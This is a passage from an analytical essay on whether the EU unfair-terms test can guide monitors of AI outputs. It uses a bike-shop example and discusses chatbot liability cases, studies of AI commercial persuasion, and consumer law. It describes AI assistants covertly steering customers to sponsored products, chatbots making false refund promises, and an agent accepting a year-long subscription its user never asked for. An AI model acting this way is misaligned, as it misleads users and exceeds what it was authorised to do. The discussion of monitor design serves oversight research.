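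The optional limit in Article 8b is a useful model for a monitor. The general test depends on judgement, and a term that fails it usually just drops out of the contract. A monitor that blocks every clause resembling an Annex item uses its harshest response on the basis of the same uncertain judgement. It would do better to refuse only when a clause is blacklisted in the governing law, or when a trader asks again for a clause that a final decision has found unfair.

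The comparison with penalties is imperfect, because refusing to draft a clause is much milder than a fine, and the owner can look for the clause elsewhere. But unlike a trader facing a penalty, the owner gets no hearing before the refusal.

### Four responses to the same clause

Suppose the AI model writes this for the e-bike shop: "A customer who returns the bike before the end of the twelve months pays €300." Whether the sum is disproportionate depends on the shop's likely loss. The shop loses about €14 in rent if it can usually rent a returned bike out again within a week, but €295 if the bike usually stands idle for five months. The monitor doesn't have the information to determine which of these is true.

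After a flag, the AI can warn the owner that the charge may be unfair, ask how long returned bikes usually stand idle, or rewrite the clause to limit the charge to the rent the shop actually loses, up to €300. If it refuses, the owner doesn't get the clause.

To compare these responses, assume that an unfair version of the clause costs customers €1,000 in total if it stays in use. The other figures are equally hypothetical:

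- A warning takes €10 of the owner's time, and six owners in ten ignore it.
- A question takes €30 of the owner's time, and wrong answers let one unfair clause in five through.
- A rewrite costs a shop with an acceptable clause €150 in paperwork and losses it can't prove. One rewrite in twenty fails to cure an unfair clause.
- A refusal costs a shop with an acceptable clause €400 for a lawyer. One shop in four with an unfair clause copies it from another website.

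| Response | Cost if the clause is acceptable | Cost if the clause is unfair | Average if 30% are unfair | Average if 90% are unfair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €1,000 | €300 | €900 |
| Warn | €10 | €610 | €190 | €550 |
| Ask | €30 | €230 | €90 | €210 |
| Rewrite | €150 | €50 | €120 | €60 |
| Refuse | €400 | €250 | €355 | €265 |

A wrong flag costs between €10 and €400, depending on the response. A missed clause costs €1,000 whichever response is chosen for flags, because the monitor never responds to it. It may cost more if the owner has seen the monitor correct other clauses and takes the lack of a flag as approval.

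At 30% precision, which is realistic for a prompted model on whole contracts, asking is the best choice and refusing is worse than doing nothing. At 90%, rewriting is best. Under these assumptions, the best choice changes from asking to rewriting at 40%, and refusing is never best.

Refusing makes more sense when there is nothing to ask and the owner is likely to undo a rewrite. For example, an exclusion of liability for injury is certain to be unfair under Irish law. If half of all owners put it back after a rewrite, rewriting costs €500 on the same assumptions and refusing costs €250. The difference would be larger if the exclusion did more than €1,000 of harm, which it easily could.

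### Whether a monitor may correct a draft

A monitor can reasonably correct an unfair term in a draft, even though judges may not rewrite one in a signed contract. The Spanish bank's customer had already signed a contract with the 29% clause, and a bank with many such contracts could collect the full rate from everyone who didn't object. The e-bike shop has collected nothing under its draft. If the monitor corrects the €300 charge before any customer signs, every customer gets the fair version, which is what Article 7 is meant to achieve. The shop benefits too, since after *Gupfinger* the unfair version might leave it with no compensation.

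The Court's reason still partly applies, because the monitor will miss some clauses. An owner who asks for ten harsh clauses may have nine corrected and keep the tenth, without penalty for trying. An operator could have a person read the entire contract after several corrections.

How much an owner gains by overreaching also depends on what the monitor replaces the clause with. *Substituting Invalid Contract Terms* (2022) sets out three possible replacements for an excessive compensation clause: the damages available under the default law, no damages at all, or the highest sum that would still be valid. If the monitor always chose the highest valid sum, an owner who asked for €300 could end up with a higher charge than one who asked for €50, so owners would learn to ask for too much. Using the default law instead removes most of that incentive.

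If customers have already signed the €300 clause, a corrected version protects only those who sign later. The old clause does not bind earlier customers, even in a milder form, and the shop may have to refund what it collected, because the Court requires judges to restore consumers to the position they would have been in without the term. The monitor should tell the owner this when it offers the correction.

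For a new contract, deleting the clause would also restore the default law, but Furth-Matzkin's results are a reason to state the rule in the contract instead. More people understood their rights when the lease stated them correctly than when it didn't mention them. A customer who reads "you pay only the rent we lose until somebody else takes the bike" can ask the shop when it rented the bike out again.

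## Testing outputs that are not contract terms

So far the bicycle shop has used AI only to write its contracts. Suppose it also puts an AI assistant on its website to recommend bikes, answer questions about refunds and take bookings. Very little of what the assistant writes is a contract term, so a monitor could usually apply the unfair-terms test only by analogy. Every part of the test that refers to a contract needs a replacement worked out through legal reasoning.

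### The terms on which companies supply AI

The Directive applies to the terms on which a company supplies an AI, but not to the AI's outputs. A person in Galway who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms of use, and the Directive applies to those terms as it would to a gym's. It doesn't apply to the tax advice that ChatGPT later writes. Whether a company's terms are fair or harsh doesn't determine whether its model gives good or self-serving advice.

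Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, examined the terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat from the position of a consumer in the EU. They used copies of 21 documents as they stood on 6 November 2025 and wrote a codebook of 59 questions, for example on who is responsible for outputs. Two annotators separately answered the questions for each service. Their answers differed in 86 of 354 cases, usually because only one had recorded any information. An adjudicator with experience of legal terms then settled each difference with the two annotators.

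All six companies made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs met the company's rules, and liable for those outputs, particularly to third parties. None accepted liability for outputs or explained how users could control them. A user whose outputs broke the rules could lose the account. Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable, because an output also depends on the model and on the system prompt, the instructions that the company adds to the user's own. The user can only reword the request, which may not work.

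They conclude that the terms are potentially unfair. The AI Accountability Lab's online summary, *Terms of (Ab)Use*, explains that they write "potentially" because an authority has to decide each case. They match the disclaimers of quality to item (b) of the Annex, and the power to change the service without notice to item (k). They call one DeepSeek clause unfair outright, which applied only Chinese law wherever the user lived. Under Article 6(2) of the Directive, consumers must not lose its protection because a contract chooses the law of a non-EU country, if the contract has a close connection with a member state.

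The study's argument about imbalance is less complete. Pandit and colleagues compare what the company gains with what the user gains, whereas *Aziz* requires a comparison with the default law. That comparison is fairly easy for the disclaimers, since EU law already entitles consumers to digital services of the quality they can reasonably expect. It is harder for the clause that makes users responsible for outputs. If the terms had no such clause and a user published an AI-generated picture that infringed copyright, national law would determine whether the user, the company or both were liable. The clause worsens the user's position only where the company would otherwise have shared the liability.

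Three of the six companies updated their terms or policies soon after the study, but a preliminary check found that several of the problems remained. A monitor for such documents would be an ordinary contract monitor with access to the full text.

### Replacing each part of the test

For the outputs themselves, the table lists the closest replacement for each part of the legal test.

| Part of the legal test | Closest replacement | Where it fails |
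|---|---|---|
| Trader and consumer | The company that operates the AI, and a private individual who uses it | Harm to anyone else |
| Rights and obligations under the contract | What the user gains, owes or loses by acting on the output | Mistakes that benefit nobody |
| Default law | The law on the subject if there is any, otherwise the output the user would have got without the operator's commercial instructions | Models that are biased without instructions |
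| No individual negotiation | The user could not influence the operator's instructions | Users who knew about the instructions and could switch them off |
| Good faith | The operator could reasonably assume that the user would accept the output if they knew how it came about | Assistants with an unclear role |
| Moment of agreement | The moment the output appears or the agent acts | Advice that people use much later |
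| Core terms | Whatever the user plainly asked for, and any clearly stated price | Requests for advice |

Treating the company that runs an assistant as the trader and the private customer who uses it as the consumer works well when there is one of each. But a bike shop might rent its assistant from a software firm that built it on another company's model, and a bike manufacturer might pay for its products to appear first. Any of these companies may influence an answer. The shop is the sensible choice for the trader because it decided to offer the assistant to customers.

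Rights and obligations are harder to replace because most outputs don't change any. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that the shop owes no refund for a broken bike, the customer still has the right to one but will probably never use it. *Lovasné Tóth* established that item (q) would not cover a contract term with that effect, so a monitor for outputs would have to count the practical loss. Once the monitor measures losses in money, somebody has to decide how large a loss is serious, a question the Court had avoided in *Constructora Principado*.

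Suppose an AI model writes a program for a hobbyist and includes a component whose licence obliges the hobbyist to publish the whole program. A monitor could reasonably examine that new obligation. But an ordinary bug creates no obligation and benefits nobody. If the monitor counts the loss from the bug anyway, it will flag every serious mistake, since no user would have agreed to one, even though running the program would be a better way to find bugs.

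For AI outputs, the question of whether a term was negotiated is better replaced with whether the user could influence the instructions behind the output. Users shape every output by what they type, so if the question were whether they negotiated the output itself, the literal answer would always be yes. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) even found that a short request could remove commercial bias. Across ten open models, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% when the user's message also asked for a comparison. With GPT-4o, an older model, the request reduced the rate from 45% to zero, while the most effective change to the site operator's own instructions only reduced it to 26%. But a customer who doesn't know about the sponsorship has no reason to add the request, and can't influence an instruction that is hidden from them.

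Under Article 4(1), a contract term is assessed as of the single date on which both sides commit themselves. Advice has at least two relevant dates, because a customer may read it on Monday and act on it on Friday, after the price has changed. A monitor has to decide on Monday, when it can consider what the operator knows and what the user is likely to do. This is close to how the Court treated exchange-rate risk in *Andriciuc*.

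The exemption for core terms suits some AI outputs better than others. A monitor should not flag an essay for being one-sided if the user asked for a one-sided essay, and a shop may charge a high price if it states the price clearly. But when a customer asks which bike to rent, the recommendation is the main thing the customer wanted, so exempting it would leave almost nothing to test. The exemption should probably cover the subject and form of what the user requested, and the price, but not the quality of the advice.

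### The missing default law

The default law matters most because it is the baseline for measuring "imbalance". Without it, a monitor could detect that an output benefits the shop but not whether it takes anything away from the customer.

A few outputs have a default law, such as the airline chatbot's answer about a cancelled flight. But no statute determines which bike a shop should recommend or how hard its assistant may push a customer to buy.

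Researchers who study commercial steering have had to build a baseline into their experiments. *CAVEAT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that shop on a user's behalf, includes a known best product for the user in every task. The simulated marketplace promotes only other products, chosen at random, so any effect of the promotion on the agent's choices shows up as a loss for the user. This works because the benchmark defines the user's preferences, which a real shop doesn't have.

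Suppose a commuter with a six-kilometre ride asks the shop's assistant for a plan, and it recommends the one at €59 a month. With invented but plausible prices, three baselines give three results:

| Baseline | Monthly price | The €59 plan in comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan that meets the commuter's needs | €45 | €14 worse |
| Plan the same model recommends without sales instructions | €55 | €4 worse |
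| Average of the shop's plans | €65 | €6 better |

Using the cheapest suitable plan would hold the shop to a duty that few human salespeople have, and would require knowing all of the commuter's needs. The average is too easy to manipulate, because the shop can raise it by adding a luxury plan that nobody rents.

The best of the three is probably the model's own recommendation without sales instructions. The operator can run the conversation again without them, and the difference between the two outputs isolates their effect. This baseline is still weaker than the default law, because it changes whenever the shop switches models and no legislature has approved it. A model without sales instructions also may not be neutral. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites evidence that AI shopping agents penalise products labelled "Sponsored" and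 favour those with a platform's endorsement. An operator who picks a baseline is deciding how much the shop owes its customers, which the test was supposed to settle.

### Steering a customer to a worse deal

The adapted test is applied first to the recommendation of the €59 plan, one of four outputs considered here. This example assumes that the shop instructed its assistant to favour that plan. The Directive itself is of little help, because the contract the commuter signs may be entirely fair and the price is a core term. A judge could consider the steering only as one of the circumstances when assessing another term, such as the charge for leaving early.

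Under the adapted test, the monitor would compare the €59 plan with what the model would otherwise have recommended. The conversation alone may show no sign of a problem. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic test to examine how an assistant can steer users through the questions it asks. In the shop, the assistant might ask whether the commuter wants a long battery range, which the €59 plan offers, and never ask about the length of the ride. The commuter truthfully says yes, and the assistant recommends the plan with the longest range. Each step is honest, and the final recommendation fits everything the commuter said. The paper's test also includes cases in which the sponsored product is the best choice, so a monitor can't just flag every question that leads to a sponsored product.

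Customers are not much better placed to notice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue through a search page or one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Share who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
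|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI actively persuaded | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI persuaded and concealed it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Because the sponsored books were selected at random, the baseline is 20%, and comparing people's choices with it shows that persuasion changed what they chose. The sponsored books were, on average, as good as the others, so the comparison doesn't show that people chose worse books.

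The same experiment included a choice close to the imagined negotiation. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the conditions. Salvi and colleagues then revealed which books they had promoted and let people choose again. In the three persuasion conditions, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. So most of them accepted the outcome once they knew how it had come about. But the persuasion had already influenced them, and only one dollar was at stake. A commuter facing twelve monthly payments might be less willing to accept the outcome.

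The adapted test can in principle determine whether the assistant steered the commuter, but only with facts from outside the conversation. The operator could supply the sales instructions and the list of plans. The monitor would still lack any preferences the assistant hadn't asked the commuter about, unless it had the assistant ask before recommending anything.

### A refund the shop will not pay

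Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop refunds unused months, and the shop refuses because it has no such policy. Taken at face value, the promise gives the customer more than the default law does. A monitor that checks for detriment to the consumer would find none and wrongly pass the output. The harm comes later, when the customer has relied on the promise and the shop won't honour it.

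The best-known case of this kind is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

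The Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fares, plus interest and fees. It decided the case as one of negligent misrepresentation, not contract. It found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care as a service provider dealing with a consumer, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The baseline in negligent misrepresentation is the position the customer would have been in without the false statement, so the tribunal did not have to look for an imbalance.

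Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. This argument is very close to item (n) of the Annex, which covers terms that free a trader from its agents' promises or make its promises depend on a formality. The airline also referred to conditions in its tariff but never produced them, so that defence failed for lack of proof. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly and others, 2024), an email discussion among legal academics, one participant wondered whether the missing condition was an entire-agreement clause, which confines the deal to the written contract, and whether it would have survived scrutiny against a consumer. Another called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis.

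Item (n) therefore applies to a clause in the shop's terms, not to the assistant's promise. A clause such as "Our assistant's statements do not bind us unless a member of staff confirms them in writing" would match item (n)'s wording about a formality. It is less clear whether software can be an "agent" under item (n). *The Bot Gave Away the Store* argues that people should be able to hold a business to its chatbot's promises through apparent authority. Under that doctrine, a business is bound by what someone does with authority it appeared to give them. The Canadian tribunal instead treated the chatbot as part of the website. On that view, the promise is the shop's own, and a clause disclaiming it looks even harder to justify under the general test.

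A German case shows more directly that the law on unfair terms does not cover chatbot answers. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. German legislation lets such associations act against infringements "other than" through standard terms, and the association did so under the ban on misleading commercial practices. The clinic replied that its chatbot worked autonomously and that a contractor had trained it only on the clinic's own accurate texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the clinic in May 2026. It treated the chatbot as a tool under the clinic's control, partly because the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the complaint by adding a new instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The clinic had, in effect,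 installed a monitor, and the judges considered that it could reasonably have prevented the false answers before launch.

The judgment was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, expects Swiss courts to reach a similar conclusion. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the German and Canadian decisions as early signs that judges will treat chatbot statements like any other content on a company's website. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that in June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. That court, too, rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

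Unlike in *Moffatt*, a Chinese court did not hold a developer to what its chatbot had said. The chatbot gave a user named Liang the wrong location for a university campus, then promised 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued for 9,999 yuan and lost. According to *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026), the court held that an AI cannot express a legal intention, so its promise did not bind the developer. The court also counted the user agreement and disclaimers in the developer's favour. The facts differ from *Moffatt* because Liang was using a general chatbot, not asking a company about its own prices. But the terms of supply helped to decide who bore the loss from a wrong output. In a consumer contract under EU law, a judge would have to ask whether those disclaimers were unfair.

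Some outputs become contract terms if the customer accepts them in time. A Toronto car dealership's chatbot offered a man $27,162.79 for his BMW. He asked for more, and a salesperson then withdrew the offer as an error and proposed $20,000. The UCDA, a dealers' association, believes no contract existed. The dealership eventually honoured the first figure, according to the Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer*, but after media scrutiny, not because of a court order. If the man had accepted at once, the argument that the price was part of a contract would have been much stronger.

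The bike shop's monitor should compare each promise with the shop's actual refund policy and stop any promise the shop won't keep. This is a test of accuracy, so the monitor doesn't need to assess good faith.

### A subscription the agent accepts

A third kind of output is an action. Suppose a tourist tells a personal AI agent to get a bike for Saturday, and the agent accepts the shop's twelve-month plan. The tourist now appears to owe €708.

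The Directive does apply to the contract between the shop and the tourist. The monitor could check the plan's terms against item (i), which covers binding consumers to terms they could not read beforehand. The shop displayed the terms and the agent processed them, so the answer may depend on whether the agent's reading counts as the tourist's. Automatic renewal raises a similar difficulty, because a deadline of ten days before renewal, though reasonable for someone who knows about the subscription, is useless to someone whose agent never mentioned it.

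But every term in the plan may be fair even though the tourist didn't want to rent a bike for a year. The legal test would assess the shop's conduct, but the agent made the mistake. The agent's developer is not a party to the rental contract, so the fairness of the contract's terms doesn't show whether the agent did its job.

The adapted test works better here than with recommendations, because the user's instruction provides a baseline. The tourist asked for one day, not a year. The monitor also doesn't need to predict what the tourist would have agreed to in a negotiation, because it can pause the agent and ask whether they agree to a year at €59 a month. But little of the unfair-terms test remains in this form, since the monitor is checking whether the user authorised the action.

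### Instructions for hurting somebody else

Finally, suppose a user asks an AI model how to tamper with a neighbour's bike so that the brakes fail on a hill, and the model explains how. The only contract is between the user and the company that supplies the model. The neighbour is not a party to it, so the output falls outside the test at the first question.

Stretching the test to cover such outputs makes things worse. The user received what they requested, without weakening their legal position against the supplier, and would have agreed to it in an individual negotiation. If the monitor treats the user as the consumer, it will classify the output as fair. If it treats the neighbour as the consumer, there is no contract from which to derive rights, no negotiation to imagine and no dealing between the parties that could be fair or unfair. That leaves only the general law, which forbids injuring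 people independently of the Directive.

The supplier's terms may well prohibit the request. All six companies that Pandit and colleagues studied had safety prohibitions of some kind. A user who makes a prohibited request breaches the company's terms, but the unfair-terms test is meant to protect the user from the company.

### Three kinds of failure

Each of these failures needs a different remedy:

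| Output | What goes wrong | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Steering to the €59 plan | The adapted test applies, but depends on facts the monitor can't see | Sales instructions, the other plans, and the customer's needs |
| Refund promise | The adapted test applies and gives the wrong answer | The shop's refund policy |
| Twelve-month subscription | The legal test applies to the terms and gives the wrong answer about the agent | The user's instructions |
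| Tampering with the brakes | The test does not apply | A separate rule about harm to other people |

A monitor that could answer only "fair" or "unfair" might well return "fair" for all four. Adding "unknown" would help with steering, where a missing fact could change the verdict, but not with the brakes, because no further information about the neighbour would bring the output within the test. The specification therefore needs "outside the test" as a separate answer. It must also make clear that this answer is not approval, because an operator that counted such outputs as passed would report its most dangerous ones as safe.

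Wrong answers are the hardest to catch, because the monitor has every fact it needs and nothing marks the case as uncertain. More data about the customer would not have changed the verdict on the refund promise. An operator can find such errors only by collecting examples that people have judged harmful on other grounds, such as complaints about broken promises, and checking whether the monitor flags them.

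### Good faith as a general duty to users

A defender of the test could reply that most of this trouble comes from its contractual parts, and that good faith can apply without them. Lord Bingham described good faith as open and fair dealing, which concerns how one side should treat another who knows less and has less power. That description fits an AI operator and its users well. Hiding a sales instruction or exploiting a customer's inexperience breaches this standard whether or not a contract term is involved. The tribunal in *Moffatt* also found a duty of care in the commercial relationship itself. On this view, a specification could simply require the AI to deal fairly with its users.

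A duty of fair dealing would cover hidden steering and careless promises better than the full test does, but it would leave the operator's own interests undefined. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) distinguishes a general assistant, which has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, from a merchant's own agent, which may have an openly commercial role. "You'd love our premium plan" is ordinary salesmanship from the bike shop's assistant, but it would be a breach of trust from an assistant that the customer believes to be independent. Nobody can use a duty of fair dealing to separate these cases until somebody specifies the assistant's role.

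The duty would also leave open how much disclosure is enough. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and visible labels did not significantly reduce the effect of persuasion. If disclosure alone satisfies good faith, an operator may persuade as hard as it likes provided it adds a label. Otherwise, the specification has to define how much persuasion is too much, which again requires a baseline.

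The test can also miss honest mistakes. Nothing in the Hamm judgment suggests that the clinic meant to deceive anyone, and the false claim had never appeared on its website. A customer choosing a surgeon still needs protection from that error. A monitor that looked for unfair dealing could easily let it through. Treating every error as unfair dealing would catch it, but the monitor would then just be checking accuracy.

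A duty owed to users would also leave the neighbour unprotected. Extending it to everyone an output might affect would cover the neighbour, but the instruction would then amount to "treat everybody fairly". Models already disagree about principles that broad, as He and colleagues found with the one about humanity's benefit. Good faith was more definite than those principles because it relied on an imagined negotiation, and the extended duty would no longer include that negotiation.

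## Choosing another standard for those outputs

When the German consumer association sued the cosmetic clinic over its chatbot's false claims, it relied on a law about business conduct, not contract terms. Such laws can apply to outputs that don't change anyone's contractual rights. But each law depends on its own facts, which a monitor may also lack.

### Misleading and aggressive practices

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers what traders do to promote, sell or supply products to consumers. A judge or authority can apply it in four steps:

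1. Check the black list in its Annex I. A practice on the list is unfair in all circumstances, whatever its effect.
2. Check whether the trader gave false information, presented true information deceptively, or left out something material that customers need.
3. Check whether the trader used harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly limits the customer's freedom of choice.
4. If none of these applies, check whether the trader fell short of professional diligence, meaning the skill, care and honesty that customers can reasonably expect in that line of business.

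Outside the black list, a practice is unfair only if it is also likely to change a decision that the average consumer makes about a product. This hypothetical consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If the trader targets a particular group, the judge considers an average member of that group instead.

Some black-list entries are easy for a monitor to apply if it has the trader's records. One bans falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon in order to rush the customer. If the bike shop's assistant writes "this price ends at midnight" and the price list has no end date, the monitor can flag the sentence without estimating its effect on the customer.

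The Directive also covers the assistant's false refund promise, which the adapted unfair-terms test wrongly passed. In a 2015 case, the Hungarian cable company UPC told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. He timed his cancellation by that date and had to pay for a few extra days. The Court of Justice held that one wrong answer to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date himself. The Court had held two years earlier, in a case about a travel agency's brochure, that a misleading claim is unfair even if the trader took all the care expected of a professional.

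A trader can break this law and the law on unfair terms in the same document. The lender in *Pereničová* stated an annual cost of credit of 48.63%, but the Slovak court calculated it as 58.76%. The Court of Justice held that the false figure was a misleading practice if it was likely to affect the average borrower's decision. Such a finding could count as evidence that the loan's terms were unfair, but it would not make the contract void.

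The Directive doesn't protect the neighbour with the sabotaged brakes, because the instructions for sabotaging them don't affect anybody's decision about a product. It also fits poorly when a general chatbot gives wrong tax advice, because the advice is the product itself and the chatbot isn't using it to sell anything.

### The American unfairness test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, works with a definition of unfairness that Congress wrote into law in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

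- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, a small loss to each of many people can count as substantial injury, but emotional distress alone usually doesn't. False statements usually come under the agency's separate ban on deception.

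This test suits the case of the tourist whose AI agent accepted a twelve-month bike plan. In 2016, a federal judge found that Amazon had acted unfairly by billing parents, without their informed consent, for purchases their children made inside apps. The tourist's situation is similar, because someone else's action created a charge the tourist had not approved.

The FTC's unfairness test can protect people who never dealt with the company. Neovi ran a website where anyone could create a cheque, and fraudsters used it to draw on strangers' bank accounts. A federal appeals court held Neovi liable in 2010, although its customers had committed the fraud. By analogy, the test might cover the neighbour, but the FTC would have to show that the model's instructions made injury likely and that their benefits did not outweigh that injury.

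A monitor that reads one conversation has almost none of the facts this test requires, because the conversation doesn't show how many customers lost money, what alternatives they had, or how many others benefited. The test is more useful for reviewing a design choice, such as whether an agent may accept contracts without confirmation, than for flagging a particular answer.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

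Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that manipulate people in certain ways. An authority has to establish a chain of facts:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These techniques have the aim or effect of distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
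4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The recitals exclude common and lawful commercial practices, such as ordinary advertising.

A monitor may detect the technique, but the harm usually comes later, where the monitor cannot observe it. The ban also leaves out many bad outputs. An honest mistake involves no manipulative technique, and the user who wanted to sabotage the brakes decided to do so without any persuasion.

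The table shows how the three tests would apply to the four outputs from the bike shop examples. The results are predictions based on the wording of each law, since no court has decided such cases.

| Output | Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | FTC unfairness test | AI Act ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering to the €59 plan | Covered if the assistant misleads the customer | Doubtful if customers can easily compare the plans | Very unlikely, because the loss is small |
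| Refund promise the shop won't keep | Covered | The ban on deception fits better | Not covered if it is a mistake |
| Unwanted twelve-month plan | Depends on what the agent's developer told the tourist | Probably covered | Not covered without manipulation |
| Tampering with the brakes | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered |

None of the three is a good rule for the brakes. Criminal law is a more likely source for that one.

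### The Digital Fairness Act in December 2026

An operator who bases a policy on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive now has to consider the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace it. As of December 2026, the act is only a proposal. The day after the proposal was published, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog noted that the Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions, and that the new rules would apply twelve months after entering into force. Until the new rules apply, the 2005 Directive remains the law.

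Most of a policy based on it should survive the change because, according to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, the proposal keeps the existing general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices, and the black list. The proposal adds ten deceptive design practices to that list, such as fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and includes a general ban on online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers.

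In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes the longer black list, arguing that many of these practices were probably already illegal but spread because regulators had to prove unfairness through complex assessments. A monitor has the same difficulty, so adding ten precise prohibitions would help it too. Because the Commission could add further design practices without new legislation, an operator would need to record which version of the list its monitor applies.

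Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that another change would explicitly treat continuing to use a service as a consumer's decision. An assistant that manipulates people into chatting for another hour could then break the law without selling them anything.

Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances. But the proposal requires a misfortune or circumstance grave enough to impair the consumer's judgment. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure. Ordinary tiredness would probably not be grave enough to meet the proposal's requirement.

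Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would regulate software agents that make contracts for consumers. *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, a Czech trade press report by Dolejš, says users would have to choose one of three settings when they first use such an agent. They could confirm every contract, confirm only some kinds, such as those above a maximum price, or let the agent decide alone. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to give basic information, including the price and the trader's identity.

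If the tourist had required confirmation for anything over €100, the agent would have had to stop at the €708 plan. A monitor can check this rule without judging whether the plan was fair. It needs only the confirmation setting, the price and whether the tourist confirmed.

### What safety categories describe

Developers of safety classifiers write their own definitions of harm, and these differ in what they describe. In *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says*, Egal and Taskin (2026) collected 174 category definitions from 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and usage policies. They coded each by whether it describes the model's output, the user's intent or the user's condition.

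| What the definition describes | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The output | 104 | Llama Guard: responses that enable, encourage or endorse violent crimes |
| The user's intent | 25 | All 14 categories in Anthropic's usage policy |
| The user's condition, or the effect on the user | 15 | SproutBench: emotional dependency |
| Too unclear to code | 30 | All 13 categories in WildGuard |

About 72% of the codable definitions therefore concern the output alone. Of the 15 about the user, ten cover harm caused by the AI system, and none covers harm that another person is doing to the user. If a child asking a homework question about volcanoes mentions that an adult hurt her last night, the exchange fits no category, because neither her message nor a polite answer about volcanoes is prohibited content.

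Egal and Taskin wrote five such messages and sent them to six consumer chatbots. None of the 30 responses reached the top rating, which required an open, non-leading question, the kind specialists ask when a child begins to disclose abuse. This is good evidence that the chatbots handle these messages badly, but it does not show that the missing category is the cause. The percentages also depend on which taxonomies Egal and Taskin chose, because a quarter of the output definitions come from KORA, a child-safety benchmark.

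In the bike shop case, the coding scheme also has no place for the operator's instructions or interests, which is where commercial steering starts. "I recommend the €59 plan" is a harmless output, the commuter has no bad intent, and the commuter's condition is not unusual. Adding a category to a typical output taxonomy wouldn't help, because the monitor would still lack the price list and information about the customer's needs.

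Egal and Taskin also warn against simply building a detector for the missing category. Many children complain that a parent yelled at them, so a sensitive classifier would flag thousands of ordinary remarks. Most safety systems also block or refuse flagged messages, which is the wrong response to a child asking for help.

### Writing down what to permit

Definitions of harm also need to separate harmful uses from legitimate ones. *HaloGuard 1.0*, a technical report from July 2026, introduces two small classifiers that check users' requests before a model answers. Their written policy has 29 parts describing harmful requests and 17 describing harmless ones, and it divides these 46 parts into 2,940 subcategories.

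HaloGuard's developers used the policy to generate the training data. For every harmful subcategory, they wrote harmless requests on the same topic with similar words but a different purpose. A pair might be "How do I loosen a brake cable so that it fails on a hill?" and "How can I tell if someone has loosened my brake cable?" A classifier that relied on the words "brake cable" would get one of them wrong. LEDGER's exceptions for contract clauses address the same problem, but HaloGuard's developers planned their harmless examples in advance.

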